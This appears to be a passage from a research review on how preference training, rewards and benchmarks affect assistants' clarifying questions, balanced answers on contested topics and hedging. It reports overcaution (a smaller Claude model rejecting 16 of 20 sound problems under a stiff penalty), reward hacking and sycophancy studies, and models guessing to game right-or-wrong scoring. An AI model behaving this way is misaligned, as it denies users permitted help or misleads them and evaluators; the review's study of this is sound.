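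The simulated users may also have been too helpful, because they knew the expected answer when they wrote their replies. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, could not. Even on questions with only one correct answer, which should need no clarification, Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it asked first and 25.4 when it answered directly. Training on such conversations may partly reward questions that draw out hints.

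Andukuri and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea for everyday requests such as recipes and career advice. They had a model question a simulated person about their tastes and circumstances, then trained it on the conversations that most raised the probability of an answer GPT-4 had written with full knowledge of that person. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so they had to include final answers in the training to keep it from only asking questions.

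### An assistant that asks at the wrong time

Khebour and Krishnaswamy built their test from shopping dialogues in which a customer refers to an item with a phrase such as "that jacket", which may fit one item or several. Their assistant was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions but not trained for this task. Its prompt described it as a shopping assistant and listed the items that fitted the phrase. The prompt included no instruction to identify one item and no suggestion to ask a question.

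The model asked a clarifying question in 51.9% of the 1,701 cases where only one item fitted, but in only 26.1% of the 782 cases where several did. It picked the right item 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% under a policy of never asking, so its questions did not improve its accuracy. With a penalty of 0.1 points per question, its average score was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for never asking.

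In most of these questions, the assistant offered to add something to the cart or help with something else. It asked which item the customer meant in only a handful. Counting question marks would therefore suggest that this assistant clarifies constantly, even though it hardly ever does so in the ambiguous cases. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether assistants ask too much. Users may be tired of offers like "Would you like me to...?", while researchers complain that assistants don't ask "Which one do you mean?"

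After supervised fine-tuning on examples of the best decision at each step, the model asked a clarifying question in every ambiguous case and in no others. The prompt made this easier by listing only one item whenever the reference was clear. The researchers then trained models with two standard reinforcement learning methods, using their scoring rule as the reward. The models mostly kept asking when several items fitted, but with each method some stopped too early in cases that needed two or three questions. A reward based on the final outcome can therefore sustain asking, but the value of a second question is harder to teach this way.

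### Satisfaction as the reward

Later-turn labels need a measure of how the conversation turned out. Zhang, Knox and Choi used a reference answer. Developers of a general assistant rarely have one, and may use the user's satisfaction instead. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show why these two measures can give different results.

The researchers had 180 people each work through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with an AI assistant. Half got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got a recommendation that followed their answers. The researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance. Each participant got one sound recommendation and two that each broke a requirement stated in the brief. For example, a participant who needed a lock fitted within a week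 and preferred to install it themselves might get a suitable self-installation plan, but with a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that it understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
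| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and checked less, although their recommendations contained just as many faults.

Acceptance rose by 15 points for sound recommendations and by 13 points for faulty ones, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept both kinds without much improving their ability to tell them apart. Some of the increase was reasonable, because participants who had stated their preferences got plans that fitted them and asked for changes to suit their taste less often (on 11% of recommendations, against 19%). The experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

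More worryingly, participants who answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault lay in a part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it lay elsewhere. They were also less likely to describe the fault when they had been asked about that part (23% compared with 37%). A question about installation apparently made people feel that installation was settled, even when the delivery date was wrong.

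If developers used satisfaction as the reward, this pattern would push a model toward asking clarifying questions, whether or not its answers improved. As a rough estimate, if satisfaction ratings are normally distributed, a random participant from the group with questions would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 57% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward advantage of about 0.3, almost the same size as the disadvantage implied by the UltraFeedback counts. With β at 0.1, this advantage would raise the share of a model's conversations that include questions from 5% to about half. The tasks and the kinds of question differ too much for these numbers to be forecasts, but they show how easily a change in what people rate could reverse the direction of training.

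Training on the same reward would also be slow to correct the model's mistakes. People who check less will give good ratings to more faulty answers, and the reward model will learn from those ratings. Developers could reduce this problem by rewarding a clarifying question only when the final answer passes an independent check, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did, and by recording satisfaction separately.

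### How often recent assistants ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) has the year's most direct count of how often models ask for clarification, but it covers models that were already dated when it appeared. Su and Cardie gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages. Yet when Su and Cardie asked them directly whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones.

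They conclude that models can recognize ambiguity but do not show it in their answers, and they attribute this to rewards for answers that raters find helpful. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The main task also asked for a direct answer, so part of the low rate may come from models following the prompt. Without SFT models for comparison, the study cannot test whether the rewards are responsible. Its results are still evidence against the idea that preference-trained assistants of that generation were generally too quick to ask what a question meant.

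Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which encourages other developers to do the same. In 500,000 sessions, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect the rate. A model classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. The data show that a widely used agent asks questions, and does so more often when the work is harder. They don't show what it would have done without the training, or whether a chat assistant from the same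 company behaves similarly.

Models that ask more questions do not necessarily ask better ones. *Knowing but Not Showing* measures only how often models ask, whereas *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores them on whether they ask useful questions efficiently and stop at the right time. The models that most often reached the right answer did not always score best on this, and changing the prompt alone could make a model quicker or more thorough.

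### What sets the direction

Developers can also write the reward for questions by hand instead of using raters. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a model that is still gathering information loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that misses every detail it needs. It gains up to 1 point for a question that covers them all. To prevent endless questions, it also loses 2 points if it is still asking on the final turn. *Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for refusing questions that the model could have answered. With no penalty, the model was best at refusing unanswerable questions and identifying what was missing from them, but its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply, and it refused many of them.

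*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model for counselling conversations while adding penalties for faults in its replies. By step 195 there were 13 penalties, including one for asking two or more separate questions in a single turn and another for questions that force the user to choose between the assistant's own interpretations. These penalties suggest that rewarding good conversation had led the model to ask too many questions, or to ask them badly. This is the opposite of the fault that Shaikh and colleagues described, and it appeared in counselling, where a good reply is often a question.

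This evidence supports the conclusion that the labelling scheme largely determines whether preference training makes a model ask more or less. The best support comes from Zhang, Knox and Choi, whose models asked more after DPO because the labels gave credit for what a question made possible. The evidence that labels on single replies make models ask less is weaker: a plausible argument, a count of all questions in one synthetic dataset, and declines that are clearer for follow-up questions than for clarifying ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi did not use single-turn labels to train a model that could choose whether to ask, so we don't know whether such a model would ask less than its SFT version. Making that comparison with the same starting model and candidate replies would test the claim directly.

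## Balanced answers to contested questions: raters' taste or developers' instructions

When a user asks whether voting should be compulsory, an assistant will often give the case for each side and leave the choice to the user. Preference training could produce this habit if raters like balanced answers. But developers also write rules about contested topics and can give them to raters, AI judges and the people who write example answers. A label favoring the balanced answer looks the same whether the rater likes balance or is following the guidelines.

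### One balanced answer or many different ones

Suppose 60% of people in a country favour compulsory voting and 40% oppose it. One model might describe both positions in every answer, while another might argue for compulsory voting in 60 answers out of 100 and against it in the other 40. Both models reflect the division of opinion, but only the first would seem to a user to be hedging.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named these patterns in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Overton pluralism means covering every reasonable view in a single response. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.) Distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as some chosen population gives it.

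"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" defines an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The Overton window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers.

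Because of the second "or", a belief that the evidence contradicts can fall within the window just because it is popular, unless developers add a restriction, which the definition allows. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window can lead to false balance, where a weak view is presented as equal to a strong one. They suggest that the model could state how much support or certainty each view has, but note that the models of the time struggled to do this.

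The two kinds of pluralism can also conflict. A model that always describes both sides of the voting question cannot match a 60–40 split, because its answer never varies, and a model that matches the split may never hedge. Training could therefore reduce one kind of pluralism while increasing the other, and the evidence suggests that it does.

### Models before and after alignment

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with later versions that had been through alignment training, a loose term for fine-tuning that makes a model useful and safe, with or without preference data. The models answered multiple-choice questions from an international opinion survey and a 120-item personality test. The researchers measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' and people's answer distributions. This distance is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

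| Model | US survey answers: before and after | Japanese survey answers: before and after | Personality test: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.57 | 0.37, 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.42, 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36, 0.52 | 0.33, 0.51 | 0.29, 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.60, 0.44 |

The distance grew in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test, and Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they could not confirm that the two versions were a matching pair. The models' answers also became less varied. But the base models did not match opinion closely either. The distance between the American and Japanese answers was 0.26, and every base model in the table was further than that from both countries.

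Preference training could explain the loss of variety, since it can make a model give one answer most of the time even if that answer's reward is only slightly higher. However, the comparison does not isolate preference training. The study also included Alpaca, another aligned model, whose developers used only supervised fine-tuning. Its distance from the American answers was still slightly greater than its base model's, at 0.41 compared with 0.38.

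These multiple-choice tests also did not let the models write a balanced answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined free-form answers to 434 short questions on controversial topics. They drew five answers to each question from the base version of Llama 2 7B and five from its chat version. They then used GPT-4 to sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

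The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and relatively rarely "both". The chat model answered "both" far more often and took the same stance much more consistently when asked again. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. They also found that base model answers containing something the chat model had left out tended to be unhelpful, so most of the lost variety was not worth keeping.

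This is some of the best evidence that alignment makes models present several positions, but what it shows about raters is limited for three reasons. The average answer grew from 37 words to 412, and a 37-word answer has little room for two positions. The researchers had no SFT model between the base and chat versions, so training on example answers could have caused the change before raters compared any answers. And they counted every "both" as pluralism, even for the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where a balanced answer would be false balance.

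Other experiments by Lake and colleagues make the example answers a more plausible cause. They put three sample questions with human-written answers into the base model's prompt, without further training. Its answers to the controversial questions grew to 203 words and became more consistent. When they chose the samples more carefully and added hints about the content, the base model's answers resembled those of aligned models about as closely as aligned models' answers resemble one another. The researchers measured general similarity, not balance. Still, if a few examples can make a base model answer so much like an assistant, a developer who writes thousands of balanced examples can probably get balanced answers even if raters don't prefer them.

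### How much a balanced answer covers

An answer can sound balanced and still leave out most of what people think. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' answers cover the range of people's views, using responses from 1,208 people chosen to represent the US population. Each person took three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family, work and similar subjects. For each, they wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and said whether they agreed with other participants' statements.

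The researchers grouped people whose votes followed similar patterns and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5 ("mostly represented"). For one question,

coverage = number of viewpoints the answer covers / number of viewpoints in the window

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the case for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by about 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and about 0.66 with them.

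Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores averaged 0.39, and the highest, DeepSeek V3's, was about 0.41. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies that a typical question has about six viewpoints, so the models covered a little over two. Combining the viewpoints covered by all eight models would raise the score to only 0.687.

A hypothetical model that covered only the largest group's view on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, higher than every real model except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may vary more, which would make the threshold harder to reach. The threshold may also penalize balanced answers, because someone who finds their opinion in one paragraph out of six might reasonably call it partly represented, which would count as no coverage. The researchers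 report that the models' ranking is stable under other thresholds, but every score could rise without changing the ranking.

They also compared coverage with people's ratings of the political slant of models' answers, taken from an earlier study. Across seven models and 15 shared questions, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because with only seven models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.5. The conceptual case is stronger, since a bland centrist answer can seem neutral to everyone while representing few of them.

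The benchmark includes no base or SFT models, so it does not show whether preference training changed coverage. It also does not show which answers people like, because participants rated how well an answer represented their view, not how much they liked it. Someone could feel fully represented by an answer that gives the other side equal space and still prefer one that doesn't.

### What the developers' rules require

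OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the *Model Spec*. "We are training our models to align to the principles in the Model Spec," the company writes in the October 2025 version. It gives political discussion as an example of why the document needs default instructions. A model could in theory work out for itself how to reconcile a neutral stance with helping a user explore ideas, but OpenAI thinks this would be impractical and make the model's behavior less predictable.

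*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, outlines the relevant rules in the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, which users and developers can explicitly override. So a model that surveys both sides by default but picks one when a user demands a straight answer may be following its instructions in both cases.

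The same rules encourage some kinds of hedging and discourage others. OpenAI recommends expressing uncertainty to reduce harm from factual mistakes, and asking clarifying questions, as appropriate, when the user's aims are unclear. But TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes examples in which the model should help with starting a tobacco company without passing judgment or raising unprompted ethical questions. A model that followed all these rules would use more pluralist framing on politics, more weakeners where it might be wrong, and fewer moral caveats.

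Like OpenAI, Meta has stated an aim of this kind. In a passage that Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote from the Llama 4 announcement, Meta wrote that the model should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". The Llama 4 model in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark was not among the four with the highest coverage. Articulating "both sides" is also a lower standard than Overton pluralism when a question has six viewpoints.

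Written rules affect preference training through the labels. Suppose that raters without instructions would pick the balanced answer in 40% of comparisons with a committed one. The developer then adds a guideline in favour of balance, which raters apply in half of the comparisons, following their own taste in the rest. They now pick the balanced answer 70% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). With β at 0.5 and an SFT model that gives balanced answers 20% of the time, training on the original labels would cut that share to 10%, while training on the new ones would raise it to about 58%. Anyone who inferred the raters' taste from the trained model, or from the new labels alone, would wrongly conclude that they prefer balance, when most of them still dislike it.

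Models may not follow their developers' published rules, however. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements taken from such documents, using each developer's own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about rational optimism by giving the user unrealistic guarantees. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version, it reported that its models followed the rules much better than its best system of the previous May. It attributed most of the improvement to better training but said some might come from changes to the rules. Its figures covered the rules as a whole, so they do not show how much the rules on contested topics changed the models' answers.

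Developers also keep changing the rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes could affect hedging. A user who asks for the arguments on each side of a settled question relies on an unsupported premise, and a balanced answer would reinforce it. Researchers who compare assistants from before and after such an update may find differences that raters did not cause.

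### Training toward a measure of balance

Developers also build evaluations to check whether models follow their rules on politics. In October 2025 OpenAI published one for ChatGPT, with the stated goal of having no political bias in any direction. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press article about the evaluation, lists some of the behaviors that count against a model: speaking as if it had political opinions of its own, amplifying a user's emotional political language, and covering a contested topic from one side. The article objects that OpenAI never defines bias. In practice, the list serves as the definition, and an answer that takes a side on a contested question could lose marks both for expressing an opinion and for being one-sided.

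A developer could easily make such a measure part of a reward. Suppose that raters pick committed answers over balanced ones 52 times in 100, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.1. The developer then adds a judge that subtracts 0.4 from the reward of any answer containing a political opinion, which puts the balanced answer ahead by 0.3. With β at 0.1, a model that began with 20% balanced answers would end with about 83%, despite the raters' preference for committed ones.

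Researchers have deliberately trained a model toward balance. An earlier system, *Modular Pluralism*, combined a main language model with several models that each represented a community, and needed a further model to merge their contributions into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to cover several perspectives by itself. The paper calls its method RLHF, so it would be accurate to say that RLHF gave this model its pluralist framing. But that would be evidence about the designers' goal, not about what raters enjoy reading.

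*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a model can look more pluralistic just by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. If three views on a question have real support and an answer presents those three plus three invented ones, its coverage is perfect although half of its views are unfounded. The survey therefore recommends checking validity as well as coverage. Sorensen and colleagues similarly propose measuring precision (the share of the views presented that are reasonable) alongside recall (the share of reasonable views presented). Training on coverage alone would reward a model for hedging more than any reference answer.

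Cheap automated judges make this kind of training more practical. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of people's ratings closely reproduced the human ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.88. They offer the automated version for choosing between models during development, and say it should not fully replace human judgments. A ranking that holds for existing models may also fail once a model trains against the judge, because the model can learn to raise its score without improving representation.

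### Whether people like balance

Developers' rules can explain balanced answers on their own, but raters might like such answers too. The main evidence against a general taste for balance comes from research on sycophancy. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched a user's views. Both people and reward models also chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one in a non-negligible share of cases. All five assistants in the study behaved sycophantically on four kinds of writing task.

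If people want to hear their own views, a model that also presents the opposing case should be at a disadvantage. But the finding is compatible with a preference for balance. Someone who ranks balanced answers first, agreeing answers second and disagreeing answers last will still prefer an agreeing answer to a disagreeing one. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare agreeing and balanced answers to the same question.

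It also matters whether the rater is the user who wrote the prompt or a stranger who reads it later. A user who picks the answer that agrees with them may simply enjoy agreement, while a stranger may pick it because they think a helpful assistant should go along with what the user believes, whatever the stranger's own views. Only the user's choice is clear evidence about how people react to hearing their own opinions.

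Defenders of the view that raters reward balance can also reply that a model cannot flatter a user whose opinion it doesn't know. With the values from the earlier example of raters who disagree, taking a side has a higher expected rating than a balanced answer only if the model is more than 62.5% sure which side the user is on. Raters who all want agreement could therefore train a model to give balanced answers to users who haven't revealed a view and one-sided answers to those who have.

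This predicts that balance should shrink when a user's opinion is visible, and it seems to. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* broke real people's comments on open-ended questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt revealed what the user believed. This drop is hard to explain if models are balanced only because they have thoroughly learned a rule about objectivity, since a user's opinion does not change how many reasonable views there are. But the drop doesn't prove that raters taught the models to flatter, because a user who states a belief may seem to be asking for help with it, and a base model continuing a one-sided text will often stay on the same side.

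Experiments on personal disputes complicate the prediction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added single sentences to posts in which people asked whether they had been in the wrong. Sentences such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often made the models more likely to blame the writer. The models may have treated self-justification as a sign of guilt, as human readers sometimes do. But a model that mainly tried to please the writer would have agreed, so revealing a view does not always make a model more likely to support it. The same paper cites contrary evidence from Cheng and colleagues, who found that models given each side of a dispute in turn supported both sides in nearly half of the cases.

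Most of this evidence leaves out undecided people. They have no view for a model to match, and they might want a survey of the arguments or, because they are undecided, a recommendation. A fair test would first ask people whether they have an opinion and what it is, then let them choose among a balanced answer, an agreeing one and an opposing one of similar length and quality. The raters would also need to work without guidelines on contested topics, since their choices could otherwise reflect the developer's rule. If undecided people chose balance and committed people chose agreement, the effect of preference training would depend on how many raters were in each group and how often their prompts revealed their views.

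## Reference answers and how to score hedging against them

A model that hedges on 55 of 100 questions hedges far too often if every question asks for the capital of a well-known country. The same rate is too low if every user describes a headache in one sentence and asks what is causing it, because nobody could name the cause from so little. The rate alone therefore can't show whether a model hedges too much or too little. We also need to know how often good answers to the same questions would hedge, so someone has to write or collect reference answers before the test.

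### What each kind of reference can show

| Reference | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Whether hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones | Whether the answer needed a caveat or a clarifying question |
| A set of correct answers | Whether a request has several readings | Whether to list the answers or ask which one the user wants |
| An expert's full answer | Which hedges a knowledgeable writer would include | Whether those hedges reflect the evidence or the writer's habits |
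| A rubric | Whether an answer contains the hedges its authors wanted | Whether other hedges are excessive, unless a criterion covers them |
| Answers from many experts | How divided informed opinion is | How sure each expert is, unless they also say so |

A single correct answer, such as "Canberra", contains no hedge, so comparing hedging rates would count every hedge by the model as excess. This kind of reference is better for testing whether hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones, but the test works only if the judge doesn't penalise hedging. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that programs that look for an exact match may also reject a valid answer because it is missing from the list of accepted variants.

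Zhang, Knox and Choi took their sets of correct answers from two existing datasets. NQ-Open consists of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from up to five annotators. About 10% of its training questions have several distinct answers, compared with 42% of its development questions. This is more likely because more people annotated each development question than because those questions are four times as ambiguous. AmbigQA uses questions from NQ-Open, but its annotators deliberately searched for other readings. They judged about 56% of the questions ambiguous and found 2.6 times as many answers to those. The number of readings in a reference therefore depends partly on how many people looked and how hard. Some of the distinct answers in NQ-Open also differ only in format, so they don't give a model a reason to hedge.

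An expert's full answer can contain any of the five forms of hedging, so it is a natural reference for a hedging rate. To compare it with a model's answer, someone has to label the hedges in both. A measure of overall similarity would miss most hedges, because "this is a tension headache" and "this may be a tension headache" are nearly identical. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) notes that the older automatic measures count words shared with the reference and so miss paraphrases, and that earlier research found only a weak link between such measures and human judgments. The reference is also not always the better answer, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred models' outputs to the reference texts.

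Answers from many experts are the best guide to whether pluralist framing is warranted. If 30 of 50 surgeons would operate, a flat "yes" hides the division among them, even if all 50 are certain. A small panel is less reliable. When 90% of a profession agrees, a random panel of five will include at least one dissenter 41% of the time. When the profession is split 70 to 30, the panel will be unanimous 17% of the time.

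### Excess hedging and agreement

Excess hedging is the model's hedging rate minus the rate in the reference answers to the same questions. If the references hedge on 40 of 100 questions and Model A hedges on 55, its excess is 15 percentage points. A weakness of this measure is that unnecessary hedges and missed hedges cancel out. If Model A and the references both hedge on 30 of the questions, Model A has 25 unnecessary hedges and 10 missed ones, but the measure shows only the difference.

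Cohen's kappa shows whether the hedges fall on the right questions. Model A and the references agree on 65 questions, 30 where both hedge and 35 where neither does. If Model A hedged on 55 questions at random, they would agree on 49% of questions on average (0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60). So

kappa = (0.65 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.31

The table adds two more invented models, tested on the same questions.

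| Model | Questions hedged | In common with the references | Unneeded hedges | Missed hedges | Excess | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 30 | 25 | 10 | +15 points | 0.31 |
| B | 40 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 25 | 17 | 8 | 23 | −15 points | 0.31 |

Model B's excess is zero, but its choice of where to hedge matches the reference answers no better than chance. Its users would see needless hedges on 24 questions and unwarranted confidence on another 24. Models A and C have the same kappa, although one hedges too much and the other too little. A report on hedging should therefore include both excess and kappa.

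It also needs enough questions. With 100, the sampling error is about ±11 points on Model A's excess and about ±0.18 on its kappa. Using 400 would halve both. The set should include many questions that warrant a hedge and many that don't. If no reference answer contains a hedge, kappa is zero for any model that hedges, even if its hedges are sensible.

An evaluator should also calculate both numbers separately for each form of hedging. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, the reference answer may be "Do you want the yolk runny or firm?" while the model answers that the time depends on several factors. Counting both as hedged would record an agreement, although the model gave the user nothing to act on.

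Jahan and colleagues prefer another measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, because it is steadier than kappa when one label is rare. AC1 suits their purpose of checking whether annotators applied a definition in the same way, but it is less suited to scoring hedging. Suppose that the model and the references each hedge on 10 questions in 100 and overlap on one, as expected by chance. Kappa is 0, but AC1 is about 0.78 because it gives a lot of credit for the 81 questions where neither hedges. A researcher who relied on AC1 would conclude that a model hedging at random was hedging on the right questions.

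### The model's own ignorance

Even a well-written expert answer can be a poor standard for how much a model should hedge, because the model may be less reliable than the expert. If a small model answers "I think the capital is Ouagadougou, but I'm not sure", and half of its answers to such questions are wrong, the hedge is justified and useful, but it counts as excess when compared with an expert's plain answer. Experts' hedges reflect what the evidence leaves open. The right amount of hedging for a model also depends on how reliable it is on similar questions and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

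Most benchmarks ignore this second kind of doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten that appear on influential leaderboards. Nine count each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Going by its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while an answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

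Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention always scores zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose between models by such scores and so favour models that guess. This pressure does not come from raters, so an assistant could become overconfident even if its preference data neither favoured nor penalised expressions of doubt. The paper shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has changed any particular model.

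Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost more than abstentions. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is c, then

expected score for answering = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns the condition into c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −ct leaves c > t. The model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below t.

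With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 60%, it loses 0.6, and at 75% it breaks even. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The journal version has 3.) Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

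### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model facing a hidden penalty is like a student who doesn't know whether the exam deducts marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the rule in each question. They tested the idea in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They gave four models the plain questions, then added a safeguard against false answers in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent.

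The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting the scores with a 1-point penalty from the scores without one.

| Model | Right and wrong answers | With the safeguard | Score with a 1-point penalty | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28% | 61%, 9% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44% | 42%, 14% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
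| Grok 4 | 49%, 47% | 36%, 15% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30% | 34%, 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would show a decline. When wrong answers carried a 1-point penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. The prompt did not mention the penalty, so this reversal came from the scoring alone. When the prompt did state the penalty, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so both models adjusted to the penalty when they were told about it.

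The models did not adjust enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when the prompt stated no penalty, but there the name refers to a different technique, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

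A model might answer too often because it misjudges its chances or because it doesn't act on a sound judgment. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) supports the second explanation. As the stated penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed flat and still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well. But the models failed to abstain even when abstaining was the better choice given their own confidence. This may be hard to fix with training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train one model to follow different confidence targets failed to teach it to distinguish them, and proposes rewards meant to preserve the distinction.

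A stated penalty can also make a model too cautious. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) paired sound mechanics problems with flawed versions that a model should reject. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, deducted 9 for a wrong one and gave 0 for "cannot solve", so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 flawed disk problems, up from 5, and Opus 5 also rejected all 18, up from 9. Neither rejected any sound disk problems. On beam problems, however, the same prompt led a smaller model, Claude Haiku, to reject 16 of 20 sound problems. If the test had included only flawed problems, this excess caution could have looked like good judgment.

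The penalty rule does not cover answers with a weakener. "I would guess Ouagadougou" is neither a flat answer nor an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave such replies out. Any fixed conversion, such as counting a weakened answer as an answer when t is 0.5 and as an abstention when t is 0.9, would misjudge some models, because the confidence behind a phrase shifts between datasets, as Liu and Cohan found. Users also seldom state a threshold, so a model that follows a stated one perfectly may still hedge badly in ordinary use.

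### Medical rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench tests whether models hedge and ask for more information, as doctors often need to do. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians.

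Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe how the scoring works. Each criterion in a rubric carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. A model's reply receives the points of every criterion it meets, and

score = points received / sum of all the positive points

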